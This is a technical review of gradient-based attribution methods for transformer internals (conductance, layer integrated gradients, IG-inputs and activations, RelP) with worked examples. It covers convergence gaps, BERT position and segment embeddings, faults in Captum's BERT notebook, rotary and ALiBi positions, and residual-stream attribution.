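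LIG has the advantage of depending only on the layer's activations at the two ends. For the earlier target $y_1 y_2$, with $y_1 = x$ and $y_2 = 4x(1-x)$, conductance gives 2/3 and −2/3 although resetting either neuron changes nothing. LIG gives both neurons a score of zero because $y_2$ has the same value at both ends and $y_1$ has no effect on the target while $y_2$ is zero. But because LIG ignores the earlier layers, a neuron's score can disagree with the score of the only input that feeds it. This drawback was the main argument for conductance.

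The two methods agree if the layer's activations move along a straight line, at any speed, as the input moves. This always holds at the embedding layer, because the embeddings are themselves the input being moved. It also holds at any later layer whose activations are a linear function of the input plus a constant. A layer of ReLU neurons meets the condition if no neuron in it or in any layer below it switches on or off along the way.

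Conductance and LIG also give the same scores along any path if the target is a sum of functions that each depend on a single neuron. Each neuron's gradient then depends only on its own activation, so its score is the change in its own function. The two methods can therefore differ only when the path is curved and the neurons interact in later layers, as $h_1$ and $h_2$ do in the product.

### Averaging gradients over blended inputs

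Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced the method now known as IG-inputs as an improvement on attribution patching. Their baseline is a second prompt that calls for a different answer. For "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for a plural verb, it is "The key on the cabinet". They blend the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, average the gradient at each component over the blends, and multiply the average by the total change in the component's activation:

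$$\text{IGinp}_j = (y_j - y'_j)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\big(x^{(k)}\big), \qquad x^{(k)} = x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x').$$

They score edges, the connections from one component to a later one. For each edge, they use the change in the earlier component's output and the gradient at the later component's input.

Blending also allows the target to be the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Hanna and colleagues use it to compare the patched model's predictions with the normal ones. With no patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. Attribution patching takes its only gradient at that point, so it would score every component zero. Blending avoids this because the gradient is not zero at the blended inputs.

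IG-inputs is the internal influence of a neuron multiplied by the change in its activation. In the example, the two gradients are $t^2$ and $t$, with averages of 1/3 and 1/2, and both activations change by 1. The scores are therefore 1/3 and 1/2, which add up to 5/6, although the target rose by 1. Comparing the formula with that of conductance shows where the missing sixth went. Conductance averages the product of the gradient and the neuron's rate of change, while IG-inputs averages the two separately and then multiplies. In the limit of many steps,

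$$\text{Cond}^{\,j} - \text{IGinp}_j = \text{Cov}_\alpha\!\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j},\ \frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}\right),$$

where the covariance is over points spread evenly along the path. For $h_1$, which rises at a constant rate, the covariance is zero. For $h_2$, the gradient $t$ and the rate $2t$ increase together, and their covariance is 1/6.

The appendix of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, classifies these methods. It calls conductance "arguably the most principled" extension of integrated gradients to hidden units and describes the path integral in IG-inputs as misspecified. It adds that IG-inputs approximates conductance well when the activation changes at a nearly constant rate. By the covariance formula, a nearly constant gradient is also enough. (One integral printed there for conductance has the hidden activation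 moving in a straight line, which would turn conductance into IG-inputs. The finite sum below it is correct.)

IG-inputs takes little compute because one set of blended runs scores every component in every layer. But conductance can use the same runs, so giving up completeness saves almost no computation. IG-inputs has still become the usual choice in recent work. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora and colleagues use its formula for the baseline they call Integrated Gradients, so scores listed under that name in a comparison are not necessarily complete.

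### Moving activations while the input stays fixed

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, took the other route and moved the activations. Most of their units are features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions plus an error term, but the same formula applies to neurons. The model runs on the actual input throughout, while the unit's activation moves from its value on another prompt, or from zero, to its actual value:

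$$\text{IGact}_j = (y_j - y'_j)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\Big(x;\ y_j \leftarrow y'_j + \tfrac{k}{n}(y_j - y'_j)\Big).$$

Marks and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their scores estimate the effect of patching the unit and have the opposite sign.

Read literally, the formula moves one unit and keeps its neighbours at their actual values. In the example, $h_1$ goes from 0 to 1 while $h_2$ stays at 1. The gradient is 1 throughout, so $h_1$ gets a score of 1, and $h_2$ does too by the same reasoning. Each score equals the effect of patching that neuron to zero, because the product is zero when either factor is. The scores add up to 2, which is twice the change in the target.

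In practice, the method moves all the units in a sublayer together, not one at a time. Marks and colleagues write that they can process any number of units in parallel as long as none depends on another, and that the extra computation grows with the number of steps and the depth of the network. If units moved one at a time, the computation would grow with the number of units. Hanna and colleagues describe the procedure as working through the model one sublayer at a time (the embeddings, an attention block, an MLP block or a point in the residual stream), with a set of forward passes for each.

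Two neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other, but they can interact later in the network, so moving them together changes the gradients. In the example, the scores become 1/2 and 1/2, the same as for LIG. This form of IG-activations is LIG applied to each sublayer in turn. The scores in a sublayer add up to the effect of patching the entire sublayer, and each unit's score is its share of that effect.

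LIG needs more computation than IG-inputs or conductance. In a 12-layer model with three scored sublayers per layer, ten steps take 360 forward and backward passes instead of ten. Hanna and colleagues describe another variant, from code by Miller and colleagues, that avoids the extra passes by interpolating the components in all layers at once. Each component's output is then a blend of its baseline value and the value it computes from already blended inputs. Later components are therefore pulled towards the baseline twice, and the path differs from those used by conductance and LIG.

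The finite sums for IG-inputs and IG-activations in Arora and colleagues' appendix lack the factor $1/n$, as does the formula in Marks and colleagues. Used as written, these formulas make a score from ten steps ten times too large. The missing factor doesn't change the ranking of units, but it affects sums of scores and comparisons with fixed cutoffs, such as the 0.1 that Marks and colleagues use to select units in one case study. The formulas in Hanna and colleagues and in the main text of Arora and colleagues include the factor.

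### Products in MLP and attention blocks

Products like $h_1 h_2$ occur throughout a transformer. For example, each neuron in a gated MLP block is a product of two factors. An attribution method can score the neuron as a whole without dividing credit between the factors, but it must divide the credit to pass it back to anything earlier in the model.

Multiplying a single gradient by the activation overcounts here. In the example it gives each factor 1, for a total of 2, just as moving each factor alone does. Arora and colleagues show that the same error occurs in a gated MLP once the nonlinear part of the gate is treated as a constant. Doubling the block's input then quadruples its output, and for such a function the gradient times the input is twice the output. Credit passed back through three gated blocks would be eight times too large. Their method, RelP, corrects this by halving the gradient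 at each such product, and it needs only one backward pass. The halved scores equal those LIG would give the two factors from a baseline of zero.

An attention head also multiplies its attention weights by value vectors. Suppose that along the path from the baseline to the actual input, the value rises linearly, as $x$, while the weight rises as $x^9$, staying near zero for most of the path and then increasing sharply. A softmax can produce weights that behave roughly this way.

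| | Attention weight | Value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| LIG | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| RelP | 0 | 1 | 1 |

RelP treats the attention weights as constants, so it gives all the credit to the value. Conductance gives most of it to whichever factor changes last. Patching would show that the head needs both factors, but it can't determine how to split the credit between them. Whether a head appears to matter mainly through its attention pattern or its values may therefore depend on the method.

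### Numerical error and the convergence gap

With enough steps, the convergence gap, which Captum calls the convergence delta, should be close to zero. It is less than one millionth in Captum's introductory example, which applies ordinary integrated gradients to a toy network. A small gap is harder to reach on language models. Arora and colleagues cite work by Makino and colleagues, which found that integrated gradients is noisy on deep models and takes a lot of compute to calculate accurately.

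Studies of internal components nevertheless tend to use few steps. Marks and colleagues use ten, as do Arora and colleagues, and Hanna and colleagues use five. Hanna and colleagues tested 2 to 50 steps and found that two steps gave a poor circuit for one task, while three or more worked about equally well. They suggest that choosing components may not require an accurate integral. They also suggest that the path between two similar prompts is easier to approximate than the path between an image and a black screen, because the prompts are much closer together.

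With so few steps, the placement of the points affects the result. Marks and colleagues include the baseline and stop one step short of the actual activation, while Arora and colleagues leave out the baseline and include the actual activation. For the product, with both neurons moving together and the sum divided by ten, the first choice gives 0.45 per neuron, for a total of 0.9, and the second gives 0.55, for a total of 1.1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, Captum's default, gives a total of exactly 1 even with a single point, because the gradient changes linearly along the path. Any rule needs more points in a real network, where the gradient does not change linearly.

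Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging the gradients at the two original prompts with no blends in between, and found this simple method hard to beat. It happens to be exact for a product of two factors, because

$$ab - a'b' = (a - a')\,\frac{b + b'}{2} + (b - b')\,\frac{a + a'}{2}.$$

In the example it gives 1/2 and 1/2. Since transformers contain so many products, this may be part of the reason it works well.

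Researchers commonly use more points when they score input tokens. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) used 20 points on six models with between one and four billion parameters. They removed the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell, with a larger drop being better. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on a test of long-range word prediction, the drop was 0.69 with integrated gradients and 1.12 with a single gradient times the input. Either too few points or the straight path itself could have caused the smaller drop, and checking the convergence gap would help to distinguish these explanations.

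Individual scores can be wrong even when the gap is small, because errors in different neurons can cancel. A small gap can also be misleading when a method has no fixed total. With five steps, IG-inputs gives the example's neurons 0.44 and 0.6. Their sum, 1.04, is close to 1, but it falls towards 5/6 with more steps. Internal influence scores also have no total to match, and Captum's *Layer Attribution* documentation lists no convergence delta for that method.

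A large gap does not always mean that too few steps were used. One Captum user applied LIG to the embedding layer of a model based on DistilBERT, a small text encoder, with a baseline made of start, end and padding tokens. With 300 steps, the gap was −0.001 on the path from the baseline to the text, but 0.387 when the user swapped the two. Both gaps were the same with 900 steps.

Unless the model behaved randomly, the two calls must have integrated different functions. Numerical error cannot explain the difference, because Gauss–Legendre points are symmetric about the middle of the path. Reversing the path uses the same points and only changes the sign of every score, so the two gaps should have been equal in size.

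The attention mask, which marks the positions that the model may attend to, is the likely cause. The user passed a mask as part of the input and another as part of the baseline. Captum interpolates only the layer's activations, and every step uses the mask that came with the input. Write $T(e, m)$ for the target with embeddings $e$ and mask $m$, and use primes for the baseline. On the path from baseline to text, the scores add up to $T(e, m) - T(e', m)$, but Captum compares them with $T(e, m) - T(e', m')$. The gap is then

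$$T(e', m') - T(e', m),$$

the effect of changing the mask on a text that is nearly all padding, which is probably small. On the reversed path, the gap is $T(e, m) - T(e, m')$, the effect of changing the mask on the real text. If the baseline's mask hid the padding, it would now hide real words, and the effect could easily be large.

If the masks differed, adding steps would not close the gap. Passing one mask as an additional argument prevents this, because Captum keeps that argument the same in every run. The gap then measures only numerical error if the layer is a cut. For other layers and other methods, one must first know what the exact scores would add up to.

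| Method | What moves | What stays fixed | What the exact scores add up to | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | The model's input, with the layer following | The model's weights | $F(x) - F(x')$, if the layer is a cut | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 |
| LIG, or IG-activations one sublayer at a time | All the layer's activations, in a straight line | The model's input and anything that bypasses the layer | The effect of resetting the whole layer, which is $F(x) - F(x')$ if the layer is a cut | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |
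| IG-inputs | The model's input, for the gradients only | The multiplier, which is each unit's total change | No fixed total | 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6 |
| IG-activations, one neuron at a time | One neuron's activation | The model's input and the rest of the layer | No fixed total, but each score is the effect of resetting that neuron | 1 + 1 = 2 |

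## Word, position and segment embeddings

A token's embedding can be the sum of several vectors, which an attribution method can score together or separately. BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, looks up three vectors for each token: one for the word or piece of a word, one for its position in the input, and one for its segment, which is 0 for the first of two texts and 1 for the second. An article on Tencent Cloud reproduces the code, which adds the three vectors and then normalises the sum. With $w_i$, $s_i$ and $p_i$ for the word, segment and position vectors of token $i$,

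$$z_i = w_i + s_i + p_i, \qquad e_i = \text{LN}(z_i).$$

Layer normalisation (LN) subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate.

### Where to attach the scores

LIG can score the normalised sums $e_i$, the word vectors alone, or the vectors from all three tables. $T(w, s, p)$ denotes the target as a function of all the tokens' word, segment and position vectors, and primes mark the baseline vectors.

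If the baseline replaces the words $w$ with padding $w'$ but keeps the actual segments $s$ and positions $p$, the attributions sum to $T(w, s, p) - T(w', s, p)$, whether they are computed for the normalised sums or the word vectors. Segments and positions affect each word's attribution through the gradients, but receive no attribution themselves.

These two choices can still divide the total differently among the tokens, because normalisation bends the path. Apart from the learned scale and shift, normalisation gives every vector the same length, so its outputs lie on a sphere. As a word vector moves in a straight line, the normalised sum follows an arc of this sphere. Moving the normalised sum itself in a straight line takes it through the inside of the sphere. If the two ends are at right angles, the midpoint of that line has 71 per cent of the normal length, and BERT's first attention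 block never receives such vectors in ordinary use.

The timing also differs. Suppose that a token's sum, once centred, is ten times as long on the baseline as on the actual input, and at right angles to it. Moving the word vector then turns the normalised sum halfway only after 91 per cent of the path, when most other tokens' sums may have finished turning. Conductance and LIG differ in the same way, and a token's score at the word table equals the conductance of its normalised sum, because that sum depends on no other token's word vector. The effect may be visible in practice. In a GitHub issue that Lightrun reposted as *Why choose model.embeddings over model.embeddings.word_embeddings*, a user found that switching between the two choices changed the scores of certain words "quite a bit" in some models.

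Scoring all three tables moves the word, segment and position vectors together. Because $z_i$ is a plain sum, the target has the same gradient with respect to all three of a token's vectors. With $\bar g_i$ for the average of this gradient along the path, the token's scores are

$$(w_i - w'_i)\cdot \bar g_i, \qquad (s_i - s'_i)\cdot \bar g_i, \qquad (p_i - p'_i)\cdot \bar g_i.$$

The word, position and segment scores for token $i$ add up to $(z_i - z'_i)\cdot \bar g_i$. If the baselines are the same, LIG gives this score to the sum of the three embeddings before normalisation. Over all tokens, the scores total $T(w, s, p) - T(w', s', p')$.

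| What LIG scores | What the usual baseline changes | What can get credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The normalised sums | Words | Each token, as a whole | $T(w,s,p) - T(w',s,p)$ |
| The word vectors | Words | Each token's word | $T(w,s,p) - T(w',s,p)$ |
| All three tables | Words, segments and positions | Each token's word, segment and position separately | $T(w,s,p) - T(w',s',p')$ |

A vector that is the same in the input and the baseline scores exactly zero, however large the gradient. People often set the baseline position and segment ids to 0, which selects the vectors of the first position and first segment rather than meaning "none". The first position normally belongs to the special token that opens every BERT input, so that token gets no position credit. Likewise, tokens in the first segment get no segment credit. This happens even if the model relies heavily on those vectors.

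### Captum's question-answering notebook

Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)* applies LIG to a BERT model fine-tuned for question answering. The question is "What is important to us?" and the text is "It is important to us to include, empower and support humans of all kinds." The model gives every token a start score and an end score, and the answer runs from the token with the highest start score to the one with the highest end score. Here the model correctly answers "to include, empower and support humans of all kinds".

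The notebook's target is the highest start score at any position, not the start score of "to", where the answer begins. On the baseline, another token may have the highest score. The attributions then account for the rise in the maximum, part of which may be unrelated to why the model chose "to". Using the score at one fixed position would avoid this.

The notebook first scores the whole embedding layer. Its baseline replaces the words with padding but keeps the opening token, the two separators (which mark the end of the question and of the text), the segments and the positions. The opening token and separators therefore score zero. For the start of the answer, the notebook reports most credit on the question, especially "what" and "important". For the end of the answer, it reports more on the text, especially "kinds".

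The notebook then scores the word, position and segment embeddings together, using a baseline id of 0 for every segment and position. In this baseline, all the padding tokens in the question and text have identical embeddings. BERT gets word order only from the position embeddings, so it computes the same activations for all of these tokens. The table below lists the five highest-scoring tokens for each type of embedding. It omits the segment values because the notebook prints the wrong ones.

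| Start: word | Start: segment | Start: position | End: word | End: segment | End: position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| it, 0.41 | comma | power, 0.50 | kinds, 0.49 | and | kinds, 0.85 |
| comma, 0.40 | of | it, 0.32 | comma, 0.34 | last separator | humans, 0.23 |
| important, 0.35 | include | humans, 0.26 | it, 0.33 | first separator | full stop, 0.17 |
| to, 0.29 | em | us, 0.26 | of, 0.29 | of | to, 0.17 |
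| us, 0.23 | and | to, 0.22 | question mark, 0.25 | comma | of, 0.14 |

The tokenizer splits "empower" into "em" and "power". The notebook's commentary says that the segment embeddings focus on the text more than on the question. The baseline guarantees this, because the question's tokens have segment id 0 in both runs and so must score zero. The commentary also lists "what" among the words with high scores for the start, but "what" is not in the printed top five, so the commentary may describe an earlier run.

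### Why 0.3861 did not equal the sum of its parts

Lightrun's *Relationship between LayerIntegratedGradients & configure_interpretable_embedding_layer* describes a mismatch that a user found while following the notebook in 2020. For the start position, the score for "what" was 0.3861 for the whole embedding layer, but its scores for the three embedding tables were 0.02, −0.01 and 0.07, which add up to 0.08. A Captum maintainer pointed to the layer normalisation applied after the three embeddings are summed and suggested scoring the input to that normalisation, but the user did not pursue this.

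Normalisation is only part of the explanation. It changes the path, and therefore how credit is divided among tokens, but it cannot change the total when the two paths have the same endpoints. In the notebook, the paths start from different baselines. The baseline for the whole layer keeps every token in its position, while the baseline for the three tables moves every token to position 0 and segment 0. The gradients for "what" are therefore computed from quite different inputs, and the totals over all tokens need not match.

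The notebook also rescales each result separately, dividing the list of token scores by its Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Suppose two tokens have word scores of 3 and 4 and position scores of 0.3 and 0.4, giving combined scores of 3.3 and 4.4. After rescaling, all three pairs become 0.6 and 0.8. The position table now appears to matter as much as the word table, although its original scores were a tenth of the size. The first token's rescaled word and position scores also add up to 1.2, twice its rescaled combined score. For the same reason, the 0.85 for the position of "kinds" and the 0.49 for its word do not show that position mattered more. The totals of 1.43 and 2.00 that the notebook prints for the start and end are also sums of rescaled scores, not changes in a logit.

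None of the user's three numbers is zero, but the notebook's current baseline makes the segment score for "what" exactly zero because the word is in the first segment. The user may have run an older version of the notebook with another baseline, or read the segment score from a table with the printing fault described below.

To make the numbers agree, one has to use the same baseline ids in both calculations, score the sum before normalisation, and compare the raw scores. Captum's `attribute_to_layer_input` option makes LIG score a layer's input instead of its output. With this option, applying LIG to the normalisation layer gives the score of $z_i$, which should equal the sum of the three table scores up to numerical error.

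A comment in the notebook's code suggests using a random permutation of the positions as the position baseline instead of zeros. The total attribution would then measure the effect of having the tokens in the correct order rather than a shuffled one, which is easier to interpret than the effect of moving every token to position 0. A single permutation can leave some tokens in place, and those tokens would score zero, so averaging over many permutations would be better.

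### Three faults in the notebook's code

The first fault affects only the printed tables. The code correctly ranks tokens by their segment scores but prints the values from the word ranking next to them. The two columns therefore contain the same numbers, from 0.41 down to 0.23 for the start and from 0.49 down to 0.25 for the end, and the notebook never shows the tokens' segment scores.

The second is an off-by-one error in the segment ids. The function that builds the input returns the number of tokens in the question, which is 6, and the notebook uses this as the index of the first separator. The separator is actually at index 7, because the opening token takes index 0. The code gives segment 0 to every token up to index 6 and segment 1 to the rest, so the separator gets the second segment's id, although BERT's convention puts it in the first segment. As a result, the separator ranks third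 by segment score for the end of the answer, when it should have scored zero.

The third fault affects the part of the notebook that computes conductance for each of BERT's 12 layers. The notebook runs the complete embedding layer, which adds the three vectors and normalises them, and then passes the result to the model through an argument called `inputs_embeds`. BERT treats this argument as a replacement for the word vectors only. It adds position and segment vectors again and normalises a second time. The notebook passes no ids at this stage, so BERT uses its defaults, which are the normal positions and segment 0 for every token. The model therefore receives

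$$\text{LN}\big(\text{LN}(w_i + s_i + p_i) + s^{(0)} + p_i\big),$$

where $s^{(0)}$ is the vector for segment 0. The notebook's maps of conductance across layers describe the model's behaviour on this distorted input, and the notebook does not check whether the model still gives the same answer. In January 2021, a maintainer wrote in another issue reposted by Lightrun that the layer-conductance case needed a fix, without saying what was wrong. The notebook on Captum's website still contains the code. Passing only the word vectors, along with the correct segment and position ids, would solve the problem.

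### Models without three tables

DistilBERT has no segment vectors and generates its position ids internally. The user who compared the whole embedding layer with the word table was mostly testing on DistilBERT, and got "not a number" for every token when scoring positions or segments. At least for positions, this was probably because the vectors were the same in both runs, so every score was zero and rescaling divided zero by zero.

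GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each word vector and puts the sum into the residual stream without normalising it. It normalises later, at the input to each block. The word and position scores therefore add up to the score of the combined embedding, as long as the baselines match.

Other models have no position vectors at all. Some add a learned number to each attention score, depending on the distance between the two tokens. A scheme called ALiBi instead subtracts a fixed multiple of the distance, with a different multiple for each head. Llama, Qwen, Gemma and many other current models use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. With $R_i$ for the rotation at position $i$, the comparison between a query $q$ at position $i$ and a key $k$ at position $j$ is

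$$(R_i q)^\top (R_j k) = q^\top R_{j-i}\, k,$$

so it depends only on the distance between the tokens. The rotation happens in every layer, and there is no position embedding to score. In Captum's Llama 2 example, positions therefore stay fixed throughout.

One could try to integrate over the positions themselves. A fractional token id means nothing, but position 3.5 has a well-defined rotation. The path could start with every token at position 0 and spread them out to their actual places. The total would be meaningful, since it would measure the effect of the distances between tokens. (Order would still have some effect on the baseline, because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier ones.)

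The division among tokens would be arbitrary, however, because rotary position is a relation between tokens and nothing in the model determines how much of it belongs to each one. For example, if two tokens at positions 0 and 1 both start at position 0, only the later token moves, so it gets all the credit. If both start at position 1, the earlier token gets all the credit instead, even though the target and the distances between the tokens at each point along the path are the same.

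### Position in relevance propagation

In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) tried to give each token a position score. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and passes its value back through the network by fixed rules meant to keep the total constant. They argue that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignored position and lost part of the total.

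For models that add position vectors to the embeddings, the repair is simple. Leaving out a small term that prevents division by zero, each coordinate's relevance $R(z)$ is divided in proportion to the two values in the sum:

$$R(p) = \frac{p}{p + w}\,R(z), \qquad R(w) = \frac{w}{p + w}\,R(z).$$

LIG divides the score of a sum in the same proportions if the baseline for both vectors is zero. A zero baseline also avoids the problem with position id 0, because the vector for the first position can now get credit. Bakish and colleagues measured position's share of the total in three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer, and found 16.75 per cent in the smallest, 22.39 per cent in the middle one and 9.22 per cent in the largest. They give no such figures for language models.

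In rotary models, one relevance propagation method works separately in every layer, assigning to a token's rotation half of the relevance that reaches its rotated query and half of the relevance that reaches its rotated key. The token's final score is the sum of the positive parts of this position relevance over all layers, plus the positive part of its ordinary relevance. The propagation rules provably preserve total relevance, but the final scores do not, because they leave out the negative parts.

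They tested the scores by adding or removing tokens in order of relevance and tracking the model's output. The table below gives the results for adding tokens. In each cell, the number before the slash is the area under the activation curve (higher is better), and the number after it is the area under the squared-error curve (lower is better). AttnLRP is the existing method they built on.

| Model and task | AttnLRP, no position | Position only | Combined |
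|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 0.779 / 7.63 | 0.771 / 6.79 | 0.796 / 6.52 |
| TinyLlama, film reviews | 0.803 / 8.07 | 0.788 / 3.92 | 0.806 / 4.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | 0.365 / 66.40 | 0.374 / 61.01 | 0.377 / 61.29 |
| Llama 3 8B, next token | 0.559 / 41.70 | 0.557 / 40.54 | 0.562 / 40.47 |

The combined scores beat AttnLRP in every row, mostly by small margins. The largest gain is a 39 per cent reduction in error for TinyLlama. The paper reports this as 51.41 per cent, which is the figure for position alone. When tokens are removed instead, the combined method does slightly worse than AttnLRP on TinyLlama's error (4.08 against 4.03), although the paper claims an improvement on every measure.

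The combined method depends on keeping a separate, positive-only total for each layer. Without it, the method does worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures for Llama 2, so position relevance does not help by itself.

Surprisingly, the position score alone does about as well as AttnLRP, but this score also reflects content. In a rotary model, it is half of the relevance at the token's query and key, both of which the model computes from the token's content. A word that attracts attention because of its meaning will therefore get a high "position" score. The experiment shows that relevance at queries and keys helps to find important tokens, but it doesn't show that word order matters as much as the words for judging a film review.

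The rule for ALiBi is arbitrary in the way described above. It splits the relevance of the distance $i - j$ into one score for position $i$ and another for position $j$. For tokens at positions 10 and 9, a relevance of 1 becomes 10 for one token and −9 for the other. The paper's formula omits the minus sign, so its scores would add up to 19 instead of 1. If both tokens were 100 places further on, the scores would be 110 and −109, although the model's attention bias would be the same.

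### Measuring position by moving the words

Another way to study position is to move the same words to different positions and see how their scores change. This works whether or not a model has position embeddings. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) does this with conductance on GPT-2, GPT-Neo 2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B. The first two models have learned position vectors, and the other two use rotary encoding.

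Researchers slid a ten-word window, one word at a time, across two spoken stories, three Wikipedia articles and three scientific abstracts. Every word appeared once in each of the ten positions, except those near the ends of a text. For each window, they computed the conductance of every layer's hidden states for the next-token logit, with all-zero embeddings as the baseline. They summed the scores at each token, rescaled them to sum to 1 across the window, and averaged over words. The resulting profile for each layer shows how much credit goes to each position, with the effect of particular words largely averaged out.

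In early layers, the last two positions got about 0.3 to 0.4 of the credit, compared with the 0.2 they would get if it were spread evenly. Their share rose with depth in all four models until, in the final layer, nearly all the credit was on the last token. The share of the first two positions was highest in early layers, above 0.25 in Llama 3 and GPT-Neo, and then fell. Function words such as "the" and "of" got more of their credit near the end of the window, while nouns, verbs and other content words got more of theirs near the beginning. The main patterns also appeared with 50-word windows on two of the texts.

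The profiles hardly changed from text to text, with correlations above 0.99, even when the researchers shuffled the words of one story. They reasonably take this as evidence that the profiles reflect the model and not the text, although a single tall peak at the end of a ten-point profile can produce a high correlation even if the other points differ. They also suggest that the stability makes the patterns unlikely to be specific to the method, but a bias in conductance would survive shuffling too. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that attribution methods can have such biases, favouring certain positions, and that in BERT this mostly happens towards the end of the input. Repeating the experiment with ablation would better test whether the patterns depend on the method.

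The final layer's result was inevitable because no attention block remains after that layer to carry information from other positions to the last one. The gradient at every other position is therefore zero, whatever the model has learned. One layer earlier, other positions can contribute through only one remaining attention block. The architecture thus explains some of the rise with depth, but it does not determine how early attribution shifts to the last position, so the shape of the rise in the middle layers is more informative.

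Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, acknowledge this limit. They used the same sliding windows on GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2, and tested whether the scores could predict brain activity in 150 fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. Their conductance calculation differed in scoring MLP blocks instead of whole hidden states, and in using a baseline that replaced every token with the one whose id is 0, which is an exclamation mark in GPT-2.

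Conductance in the final layer predicted activity across much of the cortex, apparently because it tracks the speed of speech. The final layer assigns all credit to the last word of the window, so every word gets the same ten scores, nine zeros and a one. The researchers added up the scores of all the words heard during each 1.5-second scan, which gives the number of words spoken in that time and almost no other information.

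The same study also scored the input words with plain gradients. These scores were high at both ends of the window, and in Phi-2 and Llama 2 the first word's peak matched or exceeded the last word's. The contrast with late-layer conductance may come partly from the different methods. It would also be expected if attention had already carried information from the early words to the last position, because a late layer's score there no longer shows which word the information came from.

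## Residual connections and comparisons between layers

Conductance and LIG are often used to find which layers matter most for a prediction. In a transformer, the answer depends largely on which activations are treated as the layer. Scores for the whole residual stream add up to the same total at every depth, but the total for a single attention or MLP block can vary because part of the signal bypasses the block through the residual connection.

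### The residual stream is a cut

The residual stream after any block, taken at all token positions, is a cut, meaning that every path from the input to the target passes through it. This is because every later block, up to the unembedding, reads only from the stream and adds its output back to it.

The cut must include every position, because a later attention block could attend to any position left out. The final position alone is enough only after the last attention block. In an encoder-decoder model, the decoder's stream alone is not a cut, because later decoder blocks also attend to the encoder's output.

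Conductance and LIG are both complete at a cut, so their signed scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ at every depth. If a logit rises by 6 between the baseline and the input, the scores total 6 for the stream after layer 1 and for the stream after layer 32. Researchers therefore can't use these totals to rank the layers. The totals differ between layers only when researchers take absolute values, rescale the scores or include only selected positions.

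The sum of the absolute scores reflects cancellation between positive and negative scores as well as their size. Scores of 3 and −1 have the same signed total as scores of 1 and 1, but their absolute totals are 4 and 2. The absolute total also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose a two-dimensional residual stream has a gradient of $(1, 1)$ and changes by $(1, -1)$. The scores are 1 and −1, with an absolute total of 2. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes $(\sqrt2, 0)$ and the change becomes $(0, -\sqrt2)$, so both scores are zero. Apart from some details of normalisation, one can rotate a transformer's residual stream like this and adjust the weights to match without affecting its output.

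Rescaling does less harm at a cut. In their position study, Rahimi and colleagues rescaled each layer's hidden-state scores to sum to 1 across the window. The layers' totals were already equal, so this divided every layer's scores by the same number. The profiles can therefore be compared between layers, as long as they are read as the distribution of credit across positions and not as how much each layer contributes.

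The total at selected positions changes with depth. At the last position, it eventually reaches the whole change in the target, because the model makes its prediction there. A rising total shows that the effect of the input has reached that position, while the total falls at positions the effect has left.

This matters for interpreting *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025), which computed integrated gradients for each token at each layer of Llama 3.1 models. On an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network but had little effect in the second half. Signed, complete scores cannot fade at every position at once, so any credit that leaves the question's tokens must move to the positions where the model predicts the answer. In an erasure test, replacing the residual stream at one token with an average vector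 similarly changed the answer much less in the second half.

Neither result means that the later layers do little. Csordás and colleagues tested this by skipping whole layers of the 70-billion-parameter model on ten school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the predictions for later tokens, but for the current token these layers were about as important as earlier ones. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction, which the token scores alone could not have shown.

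### What block scores measure

The output of an attention or MLP block is not a cut. Let $r$ be the stream entering the block at all positions, $b$ the block's output, and $T(r + b)$ the target. The gradient with respect to $b$ is the same as the gradient with respect to the sum, $g$. As the model's input moves from the baseline, $r$ and $b$ both change, and the chain rule gives

$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 g \cdot \frac{dr}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha + \int_0^1 g \cdot \frac{db}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

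The first term is the part of the change that bypasses the block, and the second is the block's total conductance. Either term can be negative, and either can exceed the whole change if the other offsets the excess.

LIG runs the model on the actual input while it moves $b$ from its baseline value $b'$. The bypass therefore keeps its actual value throughout, and the scores add up to

$$T(r + b) - T(r + b').$$

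This is how far the target would fall if one patched the block's output with its baseline value.

For example, let $x$ go from 0 to 1, with $r = x$, $b = x$ and the target $(r + b)^2$, which rises from 0 to 4. The block's totals are

$$\text{Conductance:}\quad \int_0^1 2(t + t)\,dt = 2,$$

$$\text{LIG:}\quad \int_0^1 2(1 + \alpha)\,d\alpha = 3.$$

Conductance divides the change equally between the block and the bypass, which behave identically here. LIG gives the block more because the bypass is already at 1 when $b$ starts to change. IG-inputs gives 2, the same as conductance, because $b$ rises at a constant rate.

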